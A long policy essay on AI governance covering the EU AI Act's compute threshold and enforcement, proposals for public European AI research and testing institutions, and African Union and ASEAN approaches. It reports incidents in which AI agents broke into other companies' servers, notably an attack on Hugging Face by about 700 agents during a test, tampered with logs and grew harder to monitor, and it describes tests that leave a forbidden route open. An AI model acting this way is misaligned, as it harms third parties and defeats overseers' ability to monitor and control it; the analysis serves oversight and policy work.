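The threshold of 10²⁵ is convenient because a developer can calculate its training computation before anyone has tested the model. But the figure measures what went into the model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability for less. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of that progress show how long the invented model's capabilities would stay above the threshold. The calculation asks how many years of improvement it takes to cut the computation needed by a factor of fifty:

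*years = ln 50 ÷ ln (yearly improvement in efficiency)*

| Assumed yearly improvement | Years until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 3.6 |
| 3.5 times | 3.1 |
| 10 times | 1.7 |

So a newcomer might match the hypothetical model within about two to four years without triggering the presumption. These results are rough because the lower two rates cover only the first stage of training, whereas the Act counts all of it.

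The European Commission expects the class of models with systemic risk to change as the technology advances and society adapts. This approach suits some risks better than others. Software firms can fix the flaws that a 2026 model finds, so an equally capable model may do less damage in 2030. But people will be no more resistant to an engineered virus by then, so a model that could help make one would be as dangerous as before. Because it would no longer be among the most advanced models, its capabilities might not count as "high-impact" on a strict reading.

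Training computation is also a poor guide to how a model will be run after training. A developer can run a thousand copies together or let one copy work on a problem for much longer, and neither changes the total counted under Article 51. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming partly because about 700 agents took part.

The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will pass 10²⁵, and the AI Office will have to read their notifications. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add other benchmarks, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original number.

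The Commission can designate missed models itself. The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include test results and the number of business users, so a capable model can qualify even if it was cheap to train. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

One of the scientific panel's tasks is to alert the AI Office to these models. It can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 90 also allows an alert about any general-purpose model that poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, however little computation went into it. Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, must agree to an alert. The Commission may then decide whether to use its powers.

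The European Commission appointed the members for renewable two-year terms, with no more than three from any country. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 against dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones. Other members include Bengio, Stix and Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The members have the expertise to recognise a dangerous model, but most have other jobs, and collecting 31 signatures may take time.

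Designation works best when a company sells access to its model and can change or withdraw it. If a small laboratory publishes an open-weight model, people may download thousands of copies before the panel votes. Designation would then impose new duties on the laboratory but would not remove those copies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq, the widely reported figure of more than 30 companies refers to those that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. The Office asked them about that and about copyright. A separate set of requests covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

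The Commission didn't publish the names of the companies that received the safety questions. In October Virkkunen told journalists that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She later said that all the companies had replied and her staff were analysing the answers.

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and self-improving AI. At the meeting Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

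The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Punto Informatico calls this an investigation but describes only requests for information, and Virkkunen told ECO on 9 November that investigations were a possible later step. By late November the Commission had not announced any model evaluation, restriction or fine.

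That start is not slow by the Commission's own standards, though it looks slow when one thinks of agents breaking into other companies' servers. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties for large platforms taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If the Commission has neither evaluated a model nor opened proceedings by early February 2027, when the six months end, developers could reasonably conclude that answering letters will be enough indefinitely.

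The number of staff may explain some of the caution. The best figure for the responsible unit, known as A3, is over 40, from Virkkunen's answer to the Parliament in mid-2026, which is the only official count. Press reports from the days around the start of enforcement disagree. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people. tportal, citing Politico, gave 37 and referred to A3 by name. That makes it a better figure for the unit than AP's "an additional 38 people", which refers to the whole AI Office.

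All of these numbers are small for the job. Christoph cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as now. The Office has hired some experienced people, including a former Google employee who leads its work on AI safety, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But it can't match industry salaries, and at least one specialist who had tested models for OpenAI has already left.

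### Models that never go on sale

A developer could object that the rules don't cover the models most likely to cause trouble. The Act's definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, and the July attack happened during a test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal specialists therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents.

A Commission official answered that the rules don't cover the testing phase but begin to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. This is a bold reading, because the definition depends on whether somebody has put a model on the market, and an agent that escapes a laboratory has not gone on sale in any ordinary sense. Punto Informatico suggests that this interpretation could lead to the first legal fights between the Commission and the companies.

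Other parts of the Act support the Commission better than the official's argument does. Article 55 covers risks that come from a model's development, and Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will pass the threshold, which is normally long before release. Both articles would achieve little if the law ignored everything that happened before a sale. The Commission also explained in 2024 that the Act's exemption for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. Still, a judge could decide that an unreleased model is not a "general-purpose AI model" at all, in which case the rest of the argument would fail.

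According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider's duties still apply to a model kept in-house if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer service is clearly covered. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model that only helps researchers build its successor, and this case matters most if AI speeds up AI research. The Commission could state in its guidelines that it considers such use essential to the later product. A court might disagree, but developers would at least know what the regulator expects.

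### Withheld models and pressure from Washington

Companies can avoid the rules by not offering a model in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could handle images and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its dispute was mainly about data protection. If developers did this often, European hospitals and firms would be left with older tools, and AI agents running on models sold elsewhere could still attack them.

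Developers are unlikely to withdraw from the EU entirely. If the hypothetical developer earns a fifth of its €30 billion turnover there, it would give up €6 billion a year to avoid a possible fine of €900 million. Delaying one model for a few months would cost far less, so delays are the more realistic threat. Von der Leyen's argument that Europe can profit from AI without the very latest models suggests that the EU could tolerate some delays. According to Cakirtekin (2026), Virkkunen has said that international companies take EU rules into account. Most large American developers signed the Code.

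Donald Trump could also retaliate against enforcement. After the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different digital law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reported. Nearly every company that the AI Office might fine for breaching the systemic-risk rules is American, and the rest are mostly Chinese. Officials who fear tariffs therefore have a reason to keep asking companies questions without ever reaching a decision. Nothing published shows that this has happened, and the Google fine suggests that the Commission will sometimes risk retaliation.

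Washington may also become less united on the subject. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Several American states are investigating the same incidents. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, it would be penalising harm to a company based in the United States, so the fine would be harder to present as an attack on American business.

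### Whether the law is out of date

Some members of the European Parliament said in May that EU rules could not cope with models such as Mythos, and they were right that AI has developed faster than the rules. Negotiators agreed on the duties in 2023, when a leading model could do little without a person typing instructions. The text doesn't mention agents that recruit one another or tamper with logs.

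Article 55's broad wording has kept it fairly up to date. Providers must use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, so a set of tests that was adequate in 2023 no longer satisfies it. The Commission can also revise the Code without a new law, and it needed no amendment to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about models that are hard to monitor. But adding new duties would take years. For example, if officials came to think that developers should need permission before training a very capable model, Article 55 would not let them require it.

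The law's reliance on developers' own reports is a more serious weakness than its age. In the invented case, the developer calculates its own training computation, chooses most of its own tests and decides when an incident is serious enough to report. In an open letter to the European Council in November, which Uuk summarises, campaign groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for the Commission to use its full powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it about computation and test results.

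Article 92 already gives the Commission the legal right to check a model. To check the invented model, the AI Office would need people who can run the agent through a realistic attack, secure machines to do it on, and enough computing power to repeat the developer's tests. The EU plans a testing facility that could provide some of this.

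## Building public research, computing and testing capacity

European politicians and their advisers have discussed several public institutions, including the EU's planned testing facility. Most of the plans are for developing AI, and testing was added late.

### A central institute

European countries share a physics laboratory, CERN near Geneva, because few of them could afford its particle accelerators alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI", including European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, want to pool computing power and researchers in the same way. *Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, is a blueprint for such an institute.

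The institute would do fundamental research on why general-purpose models behave as they do and how to make them reliable. It would also train large models, apply them to problems such as cyber defence and power grids, and develop hardware. At least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to the fundamental research, because funding tends to shift to work that produces quick results.

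Some of the work would follow the example of DARPA, the American defence research agency, with programme directors awarding grants to teams across Europe. Each director would have three months to defend a plan before independent experts, then five to seven years to carry it out. The think tank would be satisfied if only about one programme in ten met its goal. Permanent teams at a secure site would train the largest models and do research that attackers could misuse.

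The institute would release open-weight models at first. If its models became too dangerous to release openly, it would license them to vetted companies, and beyond a further threshold it would run them only on its own machines.

Representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and decide strategy, with advice from two expert boards. Companies could advise but would not govern. The think tank suggests Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members from outside the EU.

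For the legal form, it recommends a Joint Undertaking, a public-private research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of its treaty. One of these, EuroHPC, manages the EU's shared supercomputers and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a treaty organisation like CERN takes years to set up. A Joint Undertaking can also pay competitive salaries, although EuroHPC chose stricter hiring rules and had only 36 staff in 2023 after missing its recruitment target.

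The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the institute would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, national governments and companies would share the cost. AI chips last about four years, so the institute would have to replace much of its equipment soon after the first round of funding ended.

### A network of existing laboratories

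The Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a narrower proposal, a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science. Science|Business reports that the institute would give academics computing power, data and training at sites across the continent. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, had asked for the advice. She called science one of the best uses of AI and doubted that using a chatbot to help plan her dinner was worth the energy.

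Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University, had campaigned for a CERN for AI for years. He was pleased to see the idea advance but thought this version lacked ambition. It left out engineering, manufacturing and public administration. He wanted a central site with supercomputers used only for AI, and he feared governments could carry out the distributed plan by "relatively cost-neutral rebranding of rather ineffective existing initiatives". Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, promised heavy investment in new infrastructure, but they gave no budget. Hoos's research network and a robotics association had asked for €100 billion over six years.

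Defenders of the network had practical arguments. Kimmo Koski, who coordinates the group behind a large supercomputer in Finland, said that expanding existing centres would be cheaper and better than starting again. A Commission official doubted that governments would ever agree on one location.

The choice depends on the work. A hundred laboratories that study proteins or the climate can each use a supercomputer remotely, but the chips that train one large model must constantly exchange results, so they work best close together. Hoos's worry about rebranding is harder to answer, because without a budget nobody could tell whether an institute was new or just existing work under a new name.

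The Commission has since started a pilot of its own network, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). According to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, one part of RAISE supports fundamental research on AI itself. This partly addresses Hoos's complaint that the advisers cared mainly about AI as a tool for other sciences.

### Public computing for one company

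In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC offered one European project up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In return, the winner of this Frontier AI Grand Challenge would train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The Commission wanted the model to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks, although a model's size doesn't guarantee its ability.

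Only companies established in and controlled from the EU could lead a bid, and they had to publish the model's weights, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026). On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its model will cover all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

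aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* points out that a single winner leaves no fallback if the project fails. The newsletter also notes that Cohere, a Canadian company, bought the German developer Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Domyn could also be sold, unless its grant agreement prevents that. Even then, anyone who had downloaded the published model could keep using it.

The competition rules require both full compliance with the AI Act and open weights, and those conditions would conflict if the safety tests went badly. The blueprint for CERN for AI deals with this case by letting the institute keep a model to itself. Domyn has 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips of its own, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training (a rough assumption), together they would perform about 5 × 10²³ a day and reach the Act's threshold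 of 10²⁵ in 20 days. The AI Office would then have to supervise a project that the Commission chose and paid for.

The EU also has 19 AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with support for start-ups and researchers. The Centre for Future Generations wrote in 2025 that the EU capped computing investment at €400 million per factory, enough for some 5,000 advanced chips. Nineteen factories at that limit would have about 95,000 chips in total, fewer than OpenAI was then putting into a single cluster. The planned gigafactories are meant to close some of this gap by providing computing on the scale that large models need.

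| | CERN for AI | Advisers' network and RAISE | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reliable general-purpose AI, including large models | Computing, data and research support for scientists | One open European frontier model |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | Pilot within the EU's research programme | Competition, run with EuroHPC |
| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | No figure from the advisers | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year |
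| Control | Board of member countries | Mostly the participating laboratories | A private company under EU control |

A more recent plan borrows from several of these. European countries have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with public and private money, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion. As described, the lab resembles the public-private non-profit that France, Germany and the Commission had planned as part of their Frontier AI Initiative.

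The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* cites estimates that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and that the cost of developing one rises 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that costs €1 billion in 2027 would cost about €12 billion in 2029. The new lab could perhaps afford one attempt at training a frontier model, but would then need far more money or a different aim.

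### The comparison with American spending

CERN for AI would cost an estimated €10 billion to €12 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). At an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, that is €630 billion, nearly 60 times the estimated annual cost of CERN for AI.

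The gap rules out any plan to win by owning the most chips, but it is much weaker evidence on whether €11 billion a year would buy useful research. The American figure covers four companies, and much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers. The figure also includes investment that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out most salaries, which the European figure includes.

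A closer comparison is between the institute's spending on data centres, which would be about €8 billion a year, and the average investment of one American company, which would be about €158 billion. The ratio is roughly 1 to 19. Even that exaggerates the difference in research, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of their equipment researchers get to use.

The Centre for Future Generations argues that the richest developer will not necessarily win, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively few resources. But the Centre's estimate of €25 billion for data centres dates from 2024. If frontier costs grow 3.5 times a year, that sum would buy a much weaker position in 2027 than in 2024. The estimate is less misleading for an institute that studies reliability, because much of that work can use models well behind the frontier.

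### What the hundred experts were asked

In July 2026, the AI Office published advice from more than 100 experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), the experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe's position. They considered computing, and the energy to run it, the most urgent priorities. They also wanted easier access to capital for growing companies, clearer law on training data and a better chance of keeping talented researchers. Some also wanted public money for a few high-risk projects, including alternatives to today's methods.

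Since most frontier models come from abroad, the experts also advised the EU to strengthen its ability to choose, control and benefit from them. They thought Europe had substantial leverage through its market, rules, industry and strength in parts of the AI supply chain. They recommended setting ambitious targets for 2030 and cooperating with countries in a similar position.

The European Commission asked participants how to improve the EU's "competitiveness, sovereignty and security" in trustworthy frontier AI. Its call particularly targeted developers, investors and industry, but academics and think tanks also took part. The first meeting lasted four and a half hours, less than three minutes for each of 100 people, so the written statements must have mattered a great deal.

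Safety was at most a secondary part of this task. "Trustworthy" appears in the terms of reference, and "security" could cover dangerous models, but the Commission's summary of the findings doesn't discuss loss of control or what tests a European frontier model should pass before release. The experts explained how Europe could obtain frontier AI, but the AI Office hadn't asked them whether Europe should try to build its own while asking others to slow down. The office will now sort their recommendations by priority, so the people who enforce the safety rules are also helping to plan an industry those rules will cover.

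### Testing other people's models

The Commission set out its main plan for testing in July 2026, in an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission will invite bids to create an EU capacity for evaluating what advanced models can do in cybersecurity. This capacity should start work in 2027 and is meant to support the AI Office by strengthening outside assessments. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research service will also build a secure platform, with simulated environments, for testing AI in cyber defence, and will share what they learn with operators in sectors including health, energy and transport.

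Britain started testing earlier than the EU and covers more areas. By December 2025 its AI Security Institute had two years of results from leading models, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The tests covered cyber capabilities, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The planned EU facility covers only cyber capabilities, so the AI Office will still depend on contractors, partner institutes or the developers' own results for the other areas.

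The AI Office has legal power over developers, which the British institute lacks, but it has few testers. The institute's testers could help the AI Office design its tests and check the results, if confidentiality rules let the two bodies share what they find. The cooperation on model evaluation that von der Leyen announced with Britain and Canada could therefore matter more than its small place in her speech suggested.

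A cyber evaluation would give officials only part of the information they need about loss of control. In a typical test, evaluators place an agent in a copy of a company's network, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets, which measures its skill. To learn whether an agent would break in without being told to, they have to give it an ordinary task, leave a forbidden route open, and see whether the agent takes it. The Commission should ask bidders for both kinds of test.

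It should also ask how they would contain the agents, because a public facility would run the same sort of test that led to the Hugging Face attack, with fewer staff than OpenAI has.

Testing costs far less than building a frontier model. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators set an agent 200 tasks and let it try each one ten times, and that each attempt takes 20 hours of computing at €50 an hour. Testing one model would then cost €2 million. Testing ten models a year would cost €20 million, and 60 staff at €200,000 each would add €12 million. The total of €32 million is about 0.3% of the yearly cost of CERN for AI. Even if the real figure were ten times higher, the EU could pay for testing without first deciding whether to build a frontier model.

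### Would a European model feed the race?

Von der Leyen asked for slower frontier development in September 2026, three months after the Commission picked a company to build a model meant to outperform the best existing ones. People who want a slowdown can fairly object that this project undermines her request. A new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. If it publishes its models, developers who ignore the slowdown can use them. And governments that have spent billions on a model will be reluctant to restrict it.

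The Centre for Future Generations expects a non-profit to be free of the "release or perish" pressure that commercial developers face. A non-profit would have no shareholders, but ministers who have promised results by 2030 can also put pressure on researchers.

The objection is stronger for larger programmes. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. OpenAI has little reason to speed up because of a rival that far behind, and EUROPA's share of EuroHPC is unlikely to change that. A programme large enough to catch up would be a competitor, so the plans that might make Europe independent of American frontier models are also the ones most likely to speed up the race.

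Supporters of building public capacity reply that a bloc without its own can neither test AI models nor bargain over them. Negele and colleagues found that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power and that its main sources of leverage give it limited influence. They warn that Europe may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic weight.

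Clubic reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 temporarily went offline for foreign nationals, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the White House's request. A European hospital that depended on such a model could lose access to it because of a decision in Washington.

But officials can test a frontier model without having built one, as the British institute does. Experience training large models would make them better testers, although they could get much of that experience by training smaller ones.

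The claim about bargaining is stronger, but the evidence is divided. The experts who advised the AI Office thought Europe had substantial leverage, while Negele and colleagues thought it had little. One obvious asset is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips. None of the assets the experts listed requires a European frontier model. Such a model would help mainly if a foreign supplier threatened to cut off access, and it would have to be good enough to replace the one Europe would lose.

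The experts called models behind the frontier an imperfect substitute, but how well these models work depends on the use. The experts are probably right about cyber defence, where an attacker may have a newer model than the defender. Last year's model would be good enough for writing hospital letters.

### Choosing the mission first

An official can compare the proposals by asking what each institution would do if developers slowed down. A testing centre and reliability researchers would continue their work, and the centre would have more time for each model. A laboratory that maintains a fallback model would find it easier to keep up. A laboratory whose mission is to beat the best models would have to stop, ask for an exemption or argue against the slowdown. The race objection is decisive only against that last mission, and it stops being decisive there if the slowdown has already failed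 and Europe has given up on it.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by independent experts, combines several aims, including economic strength and protection from shocks caused by AI. One institution would struggle to serve these two aims together, because releasing a new model early might help the economy, while protection might require researchers to hold it back.

The blueprint for CERN for AI has the same tension. The Centre for Future Generations makes trustworthy AI central to the institute's mission, but also wants the institute to be able to push the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems further one day. Its governance plan would let members agree in advance on thresholds for stricter oversight. Members could use these thresholds to resolve the tension, for example by forbidding any training run likely to exceed the best existing model until outside evaluators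 had approved the safeguards and members had voted to proceed.

The European Future AI Lab will need such a rule sooner. According to Telecompaper, the lab's purpose is to work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. It could do this by building a dependable fallback or by trying to overtake OpenAI. The governments that fund the lab have until the spring of 2027 to state in writing which goal they intend.

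## What a bloc without binding powers can do

Most governments in Africa and Southeast Asia cannot afford a frontier laboratory, and their hospitals, schools and firms mostly use AI built elsewhere. The African Union, with 55 members, and ASEAN, with 11, cannot order a developer to hand over a model for testing, as the AI Office can, and cannot easily bind their own members. They can still publish guidance, test models, agree on terms for buying AI, record AI incidents and negotiate as a group. How much of this work they direct at advanced AI depends on what their members want from AI policy.

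### What African governments emphasise

For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also read national AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union's own strategy. They rated all these texts by hand because the collection was too small and varied for a computer to sort reliably.

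All 14 strategies got the top rating for their emphasis on development. So did the public statements of every government except Morocco's, which got a medium. Nigeria hopes AI will help it become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. The ratings for safety vary much more:

| Prominence of safety | Strategies | Public statements, by government or bloc |
|---|---|---|
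| High | 2 | 1 |
| Medium-high | 5 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 3 |
| Low | 6 | 4 |

Where governments do discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Some of these harms have already happened. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of more capable frontier models. Morocco went furthest on advanced AI. Kenya's strategy is also a partial exception, because it treats the power of platforms and "data colonialism" as governance problems.

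Nine governments and the African Union appear in both sets of ratings. Four of them (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Ghana and Rwanda) give safety less prominence in their public statements than in their strategies, with Ethiopia dropping from medium-high to low. Only South Africa gives it more prominence in its statements. Anyone who read only the strategies would therefore overestimate how much some leaders talk about risk.

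Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than a government can soon deliver. They counted only statements in which AI was the main subject, and left some out because of language problems. They also point out that most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample covers the most active ones. They did the coding themselves and report no check by an independent reader. Their measure of detail gives 13 of the 14 strategies the same score, so it can't distinguish plans a government could carry out from plans it couldn't. The general pattern is believable, but the difference between a "medium" and a "medium-high" should not influence policy.

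### Scarcity and outside influence

One explanation for the pattern is that these governments have sensible priorities. A health minister who is short of nurses will care more about a tool that reads X-rays than about a model that might escape its developer's control. On this view, AI safety is a luxury that countries can leave until later.

Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but object that disinformation and job losses are not distant problems, and that dependence on foreign systems is already growing. They also suspect outside influence, citing research by Khanal and colleagues on how large technology companies affect which issues governments prioritize.

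Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. Rwanda and Ethiopia are much poorer than Egypt, yet their strategies give safety more prominence. American federal documents also barely cover the concentration of power, though the United States is a rich country. Iluobe and Selvan offer a simpler explanation, that officials find familiar harms easier to regulate. Hung and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the American documents.

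The evidence for company influence is weaker. Iluobe and Selvan have no drafts, meeting records or funding data to show that a company changed an African strategy. In Southeast Asia, at least one link is documented: Google's charitable arm supported two studies of digital and AI readiness that the ASEAN Foundation developed with senior digital officials. But those studies found that people were adopting AI faster than institutions could prepare for it. In Vietnam, almost 90% of students used generative AI but only about a quarter had formal training, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). Google's funding did not prevent criticism, although sponsors can also influence which questions researchers ask.

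Because its resources are scarce, Zambia can reasonably leave testing AI models for bioweapons knowledge to the UK. But it should still find out how many of its public services would stop if one foreign company withdrew its model, since a few civil servants could do that work.

### The African Union's strategy

Representatives of the African Union's member states adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, call it a "guiding light" for countries writing their own rules. Member states are responsible for implementing the strategy.

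Most of its fifteen action areas concern adoption, skills, data, investment and cooperation. Its list of main risks includes carbon emissions, bias, job losses, election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge, but not loss of control. An auditor who stopped at that list would miss several proposals that could apply to advanced AI:

- a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, which would study risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure;
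- an independent ethics board to review plans for "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies;
- African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks;
- a leading role for the African Union Commission in global debates on AI governance and "existential risks".

The ethics board would probably have few plans to review. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and large language models, and the board could not make an American developer apply for review.

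The strategy has no budget. The African Union plans to write a financing strategy, create a regional fund from public and private money, and hold two financing forums by 2030. It set aside 2025 and 2026 for building institutions, including the centres of excellence, and will review progress in 2027. Work on the core projects starts in 2028, which will be after the change they were supposed to prepare for if Lifland and colleagues are right about a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

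### ASEAN's guides, network and treaty

ASEAN started with guidance for its members. According to its secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* (2025), the bloc adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 as a "baseline standard". In January 2025, digital ministers approved a roadmap for responsible AI up to 2030 and an expanded guide that covers generative AI.

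In October 2025 ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration to create an AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as voluntary and non-binding. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. The leaders left its working arrangements and funding to ministers, with Malaysia in charge of the next steps.

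Progress since then has been slow. Digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). In July, nine months after the declaration, the network still did not formally exist, though the secretary-general promised that it would be "formally established within this year" (ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026)).

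ASEAN can create binding rules when all its members sign a treaty. On 14 November 2026, ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, the bloc's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy. It covers AI, payments, data flows and cybersecurity, and should enter into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027. The Asian Development Bank will pledge up to $5 billion by 2030 to help members carry it out, according to The Business Times' *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*.

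The treaty is unlikely to produce rules for frontier models soon. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, said in September that ASEAN members' AI agreements usually cover technical cooperation and training, and that members would have to negotiate specific programmes after the treaty takes effect (SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026)). The treaty took several years to negotiate, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026).

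Three days after the signing, ASEAN and India promised to promote responsible use of AI in disaster management, including early warning (IANS, *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management*, 2026). This is a reasonable priority for countries that face typhoons and floods every year.

### Comparing the instruments

Neither bloc has to wait for a treaty to use the following instruments.

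| Instrument | Powers needed | Money needed | Use for present AI | Use for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common guidance | Members' agreement on a text | Very little | High | Low |
| Shared testing institute | None for models on sale; the developer's consent for unreleased ones | A steady annual budget | High | High, if developers cooperate |
| Joint purchasing conditions | Each government's normal power to sign contracts | Little, mostly for lawyers | High | Moderate |
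| Common incident register | Agreement on one form | A small permanent staff | High | Moderate |
| Joint voice | A mandate from members | Travel and expert staff | Low | Potentially high |

**Common guidance** is the easiest thing for a bloc to produce, but also the easiest to ignore. It can save a small ministry from writing its own rules for AI in hospitals, but a developer in California has no reason to read it before training a model.

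It is also hard to know whether guidance has worked. In July 2024 the African Union counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies. By mid-2026 Iluobe and Selvan had found strategies or frameworks from nine others. Seven of the nine had already taken significant steps towards an AI policy when the continental strategy came out, so their policies may not have resulted from it. Each bloc could ask its members to report every year which parts of the guidance, if any, they had put into law, and publish the answers.

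**A shared testing institute** would do more to make both present uses of AI and advanced AI safer. Iluobe and Selvan cite work by Ireri and colleagues showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions, partly because of the continent's many languages. A model might give sound medical advice in English but dangerous advice in Amharic, or refuse to help with a cyberattack when asked in English but help when asked in Hausa. The same local testers could check for both problems.

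Such a team could be quite cheap. As an illustration, twelve people at €60,000 each, plus €1 million for computing and access to models, would cost €1.72 million a year. Split equally, that is about €31,000 for each member of the African Union or €156,000 for each member of ASEAN. The team could not match the British institute, but it could test what the institute is likely to miss.

The institute could not make developers fix the problems it found or show it their models before release. It could also lose its best testers to the companies. If the companies paid for it, governments would have good reason to doubt its results. Working with institutes elsewhere would help it get access to models. AI Safety Asia (2026), which organised a session on AI crises at a summit in India, argues that joint testing also builds the trust regulators need to call one another and check facts during an emergency.

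**Joint purchasing conditions**, unlike guidance, bind suppliers by contract, even when the bloc has no binding powers. The African Union already recommends standards for public procurement of AI. Members could all require suppliers to report serious incidents within five days, show test results in local languages, give six months' notice before withdrawing a model and let the customer switch to another. These terms would protect a hospital from a faulty tool today and from suddenly losing access to a more capable model later.

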